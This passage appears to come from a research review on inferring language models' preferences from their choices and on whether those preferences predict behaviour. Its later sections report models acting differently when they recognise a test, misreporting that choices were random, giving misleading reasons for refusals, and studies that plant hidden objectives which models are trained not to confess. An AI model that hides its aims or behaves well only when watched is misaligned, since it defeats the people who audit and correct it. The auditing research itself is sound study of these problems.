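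The formula holds exactly for the probabilities, but treating a logit as a utility requires a further assumption. Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals κ times the option's utility, plus a constant that is the same for both options, and that κ does not change between questions. A logit also reflects habits such as favouring the letter A, which act like the default in Ortega and Braun's model. Buchanan and Foster remove the effect of the label by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose that one portfolio is worth 2 logits more than the other, and that the label A adds 1. A's logit minus B's is then 3 when the better portfolio is A, and −1 when it is B. Half the difference between these two values is 2, which is the part due to the portfolios.

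They then test the choices in six ways and score each from 0 to 1:

| Property | What a perfect score requires | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the labels offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
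| Transitivity | Its rankings of three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio does not change the odds between the other two | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models almost always ranked the portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed with irrelevant features of the question. Position decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was clearly better, 14 per cent of those in which the model had to trade return against risk, and 42 per cent of those in which the two portfolios were designed to be equally good. A constant bias would produce this pattern, since it matters most when the options are close, but the bias varied. For Qwen 3 8B, its average even changed sign when Buchanan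 and Foster used a different sample of portfolios. A single term for position, like the one Wang and colleagues use, may therefore remove only part of the effect.

Low reflexivity and independence scores can be misleading, because both measures depend on the size of a model's logits as well as on its consistency. Gemma 4 scores 0.00 on reflexivity and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.84, but Gemma 4's logits respond about 38 times as strongly to a portfolio's return. On the pairs that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk attitudes, Gemma 4's average position bias was worth about 0.4 percentage points of return, and Llama's was worth about 4.5. Llama's bias was therefore larger by this measure, even though Gemma 4 has the lower reflexivity score.

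To estimate risk attitudes, they assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the utility

V = μ − ρ(μ² + σ²),

where ρ measures risk aversion. All 12 models had a positive ρ, ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. The difference can change what a model buys. Given a choice between a 6 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 10 per cent return with a standard deviation of 30, these estimates imply that Ministral would prefer the safer portfolio and Qwen the riskier one.

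For some models, however, the estimate depends on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, ρ for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral. Ministral's fell from 0.011 to 0.004. These changes are at least as large as the differences between models, so it would be misleading to describe either model as having one attitude to risk. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings, which is much better evidence of a stable preference.

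Position bias grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain their reasoning before choosing. This does not contradict the smaller biases that Wang and colleagues found in reasoning models, because developers had trained many of those models to reason at length, whereas these four were only following an instruction in the prompt.

Buchanan and Foster also checked whether their method could recover a preference they had trained into a model. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if ρ were 0.0001 and another as if it were 0.0045. Using portfolios that neither version had seen in training, they estimated ρ as 0.00009 and 0.0046. The method therefore works when a model has a utility function of the assumed form, but the test does not show that other models have one. Buchanan and Foster call the models' choices revealed preferences, but the choices are still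 hypothetical because nobody buys the portfolios.

### Separating what a model wants from what it believes

Most decisions that people might delegate to a model also depend on its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, study medical diagnosis, where a model might diagnose an illness because it assigns the illness a high probability or because it gives extra weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis. As with the judge's bail decisions, the preferences that the choices imply depend on the beliefs behind them.

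Yamin and colleagues separate the two by asking each model for the probability of illness and, in a separate conversation, for its decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then use a softmax choice rule to estimate the penalty each model assigns to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Because β is unknown, the fit gives only the ratios between these penalties. The method also requires that the probability a model reports is the one that guides its decision. Yamin and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they elicited this probability in other ways.

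They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on four diagnostic tasks. They measured coherence as the percentage of decisions that were optimal given the model's reported probabilities and estimated costs. They describe the models' consistency as substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues describe it as only moderate. The measure is lenient in one respect, because a model that diagnosed every patient as ill could get a perfect score if its estimated cost for missing an illness were high enough.

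Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the costs they would use. All the models did poorly at describing the costs that best explained their decisions, even when given a particular patient's case.

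## Whether fitted preferences predict what language models do

A language model may choose consistently between imagined outcomes without ever working towards the ones it picks, just as a person who tells a pollster they would rather save pandas than cockroaches may never give money to either. The utilities fitted to the model's choices matter in practice only if they also predict how it writes, advises and acts when nobody asks it to choose.

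### Writing for a favourite cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, worked harder when offered outcomes they had chosen. Zhou and Ackerman first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit each model's utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals, and enacting different policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fit.

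Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a contest and promised that if the model's piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which piece was better.

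The panel compared 8,400 pairs and declared a tie in 54 per cent of them. The table excludes these ties. It also shows what happened when Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt.

| First prompt compared with second | First piece judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome, disfavoured outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Appeal for great effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
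| "You are world-class", "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The favoured outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas an appeal for effort did in 25. Knowing only which of two pieces the panel preferred provides 0.22 bits of information about which prompt contained the appeal, but 0.0004 bits about which piece the model wrote for its favoured outcome, or 0.004 at the upper end of the interval.

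The comparison prompt in the effort experiment offered money for a children's hospital. Pieces written for a favoured outcome were no better than pieces written for this prompt (48.6 per cent), but adding an appeal for effort to the prompt improved the writing considerably, so the models were not already doing their best. The offers did not seem too small, because wider gaps in utility did not lead to wider gaps in quality. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

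Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities do not describe desires that motivate a model. But a model that did have such desires might also have ignored the offer. If it weighed the offer as an economist would, it would work harder only when

q × Δ × u > c,

where q is its probability that the sponsor will really pay, Δ is how much extra effort raises its chance of winning, u is how much better the outcome is than nothing, and c is the cost of the effort. A model that gave the offer a 1 per cent chance of being genuine, and thought that effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, would count the outcome at a thousandth of its value. Forced choices do not reveal q, Δ or c, and they measure only differences in u.

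Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether the models believed the offer. In the online discussion *do llms have desires*, a reader says it is hard to tell a model, in a realistic way, that lives depend on its essay. The person replying agrees that this is tricky, since a model will also notice any hint about what the experimenter wants.

The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models did not simply skip the sentence about the sponsor. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and such training could make a model respond to the words whether or not it believed them. The models' motives therefore remain unclear because the results are ambiguous. It is less likely that the models concealed their motives, because they had readily named their favourites in the forced choices.

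### Where preferences carry over

Fitted preferences predict behaviour much better when the behaviour resembles the choices used to fit them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute ranked the preferences of five unnamed models among 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two entities a user should support. The rankings based on this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original rankings. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they preferred less.

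The models' advice is only modest evidence that their preferences influence other behaviour, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are nearly the same question. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, and they acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

In a test further from the original choice, Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they had too few trials to detect a small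 one.

They suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may override the models' preferences, which could then reappear where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be learned associations that affect how a model ranks things but little else. The experiments kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had time to plan.

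Models sometimes gave misleading explanations for refusing. On the reading task, one model was more likely to say that answering would be cheating when it liked the entity less. Anyone who read a single refusal would think the model was following a rule about cheating. The preference shows up only in how often the model applies the rule to different entities, and these counts do not show whether the model was hiding its reason or did not know it.

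In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in a task where a model's answer directly decided the outcome. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They set the threshold at the model's own median estimate, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 58 per cent.

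At 90 per cent, the side the estimate falls on gives about 0.53 bits of information about which side was good. The contrast with the essays may arise partly because Δ is now 1, since the estimate decides the outcome, and c is close to zero, since writing a different number takes no extra work. But the studies also used different models, and the choice between a good and a bad cause does not depend on any one model's ranking. Some of the bias could also come from a wish to please the user, who presumably prefers the good cause. When the estimate only decided whether the user or a friend would pick the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly.

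Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values partly from the biased estimates, so this task cannot show that preferences measured elsewhere predict behaviour. They tested that in two other experiments. In one, models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, were asked to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. Models tended to pick the activities they had rated highly. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often a model picked it ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 among the models tested without tools. When the models could flip a virtual coin, the correlation almost disappeared.

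A model might also avoid a slaughterhouse tour for the users' sake. Betley and colleagues therefore asked the models how good each activity would be for the user. Most models' own preferences still predicted their picks after accounting for these ratings, but the ratings predicted Claude Opus 4.8's picks better than its own preferences did. An observer who had only the picks could not tell whether a model was following its own preferences or acting out of concern for the user.

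The other experiment measured persistence, which is closer to the effort that Zhou and Ackerman were looking for. Models had to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and Betley and colleagues counted each model's attempts before it gave up. Models tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. A model might also stop sooner because a recipient made it suspicious of the request, which would lower the count just as dislike would.

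*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether preferences fitted only to models' answers to direct questions predict their moves in games. The comparison covers only the last round of each game, because earlier moves also depend on how far ahead a model plans and how much it discounts the future. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and effects on the environment varied with the game and the model.

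Studies of values show a similar gap between answers and actions. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hua Shen and colleagues, who found that models' stated values often differed from the actions they chose in light of those values, and a 2026 study in which different models stated almost identical values but often behaved in ways that didn't match them. Some researchers compare a model's answer to an abstract moral question with its answer to a detailed story about a runaway trolley, and call the second answer a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the model has no reason to think it is facing a real trolley, so on the definitions used here both answers are stated preferences.

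### When a model recognises the test

All these experiments are tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain unwanted preference. A model with the preference acts on it in 30 per cent of trials when it thinks the situation is real, and in 1 per cent when it recognises a test. A model without the preference never acts that way. The observer runs 20 trials and never sees the behaviour.

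If the observer assumes that the model believed the trials were real, he will put the probability of the preference below 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the model recognised all the trials as a test. Then a model with the preference would pass all 20 about 65 per cent of the time, and the probability of the preference falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. More trials of the same kind would hardly help, since a model that recognised the first 20 would probably recognise the next 20. As in the fruit game, the observer has to take into account what the agent believes about being watched.

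Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported evidence of such an effect in September 2025. In their experiments, models covertly took forbidden actions less often when they were more aware of being evaluated.

Betley and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2026. When they told models in a note that the giraffe question was part of an evaluation, the bias towards the good cause fell on average. Without the note, most models described the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, but only models with public weights called the question a test in their reasoning. For most of the others, Betley and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning. When they read the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, about 5 per cent of it mentioned a test. This figure excludes any cases where the model recognised the test without mentioning it. According to Betley and colleagues,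 recent system cards for Claude models report high honesty overall, with exceptions involving awareness of being evaluated or graded.

Recognising a test can make a model look better than it is, but it can also hide how much the model cares about something. A model that believed Zhou and Ackerman's contest was an experiment would have good reason to doubt that the sponsor existed, so its essays would understate how much it cared about the prize. Slama and colleagues also list awareness of being tested as a limitation of their study, but say its effect on their results is unclear.

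### What the inside of a model can add

Information from inside the model might separate explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Let R be the model's preferences, B its observed behaviour and M some measurement of its internal activity. Then

H(R | B, M) ≤ H(R | B),

so on average the measurement cannot leave an ideal observer more uncertain. A particular reading may still increase their doubt, and the inequality says nothing about how to interpret M. To update on a measurement, the observer needs to know how probable it is under each hypothesis about R, much as they need a planner to interpret behaviour.

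*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes measurements of this kind on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers trained linear probes on each model's internal activity to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a direction in that activity, which they call a preference vector, that tracked the model's preferences as they changed between prompts and situations. They also steered Gemma by changing its activity along this direction. Unlike probing, steering can provide evidence that a model uses a quantity when it chooses.

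A model can adopt personas with very different preferences, and the vector tracks those differences. The vector therefore helps to explain how the model chooses, but measuring it under one persona may not show what the model would favour under another. The observer has to decide whether to attribute the preference to the model or only to the persona.

The reasoning a model writes before answering is easier to read than its activations, but it does not always reliably show how the model reached its answer. In one example from Betley and colleagues, a bet benefits a good cause if the model estimates fewer than 40 million giraffe spots. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows successive estimates of 54, 52.6, 48 and 41 million before a final answer of 36 million. While revising its estimate, the model repeatedly states that it is ignoring the bet and giving its honest best estimate.

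The sequence of estimates reveals more than the statements do. Across many runs, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates drifted up when a high answer helped the good cause and down when a low one did. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good side. Betley and colleagues say that Claude models either don't notice what they are doing or are dishonest about it. Only the second would be concealment, and the models' reasoning doesn't show which is true.

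The evidence is clearer in some runs of the leisure experiment, where models decided in their reasoning to pick a particular activity and then told the user the choice was random. This hides the preference from the user, although the same model may state it freely when asked for a rating.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers can test whether their methods find hidden objectives by training a model to have one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, and to not reveal that it was doing so. They asked four teams who did not know about this objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and unusual prompts, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

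In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on invented documents that described it. They then used two other methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right, so a successful audit could still leave up to 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which guess was correct.

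The table shows some of the success rates. In three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator to use.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Helper's passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper's prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper's opening words for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
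| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Answers after steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the same three prompting methods did no better than ordinary chat. With it, they worked best on models trained on documents, where text completion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on demonstrations showed modest gains, which largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Tools that use a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made little difference for models trained on demonstrations.

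Some tools made the investigator worse. This is consistent with the rule that more information cannot hurt on average, because that rule describes an ideal observer with unlimited time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes used a tool too little, mistook noise for evidence, or saw useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. Each investigation also had a limited length, so using a poor tool left less room for questions.

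Although these models had learned not to confess, some of their behaviours were easier to find than others. Flattery appears in ordinary answers, and the investigator reliably found it by chatting. A loyalty that affects only certain political questions may stay hidden because the investigator never asks those questions.

In October 2026, *How to train your model organism* reported newer audits of clinical models with planted biases. (Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.) The auditing agent had 15 turns, and each use of an interpretability tool took two. The agent's success using prompts alone correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's reasoning openly relied on its bias when it gave a biased answer. Prompt-only audits therefore worked best on models whose reasoning stated the bias, and the Claude models that denied any influence on their giraffe estimates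 would presumably be harder to audit this way.

An audit that finds nothing can still leave a substantial chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have a hidden behaviour or not, and runs an audit that detects such behaviours 58 per cent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour falls only from 50 to 30 per cent. AuditBench can't measure an audit's false positive rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour and the investigator always had to offer ten guesses.
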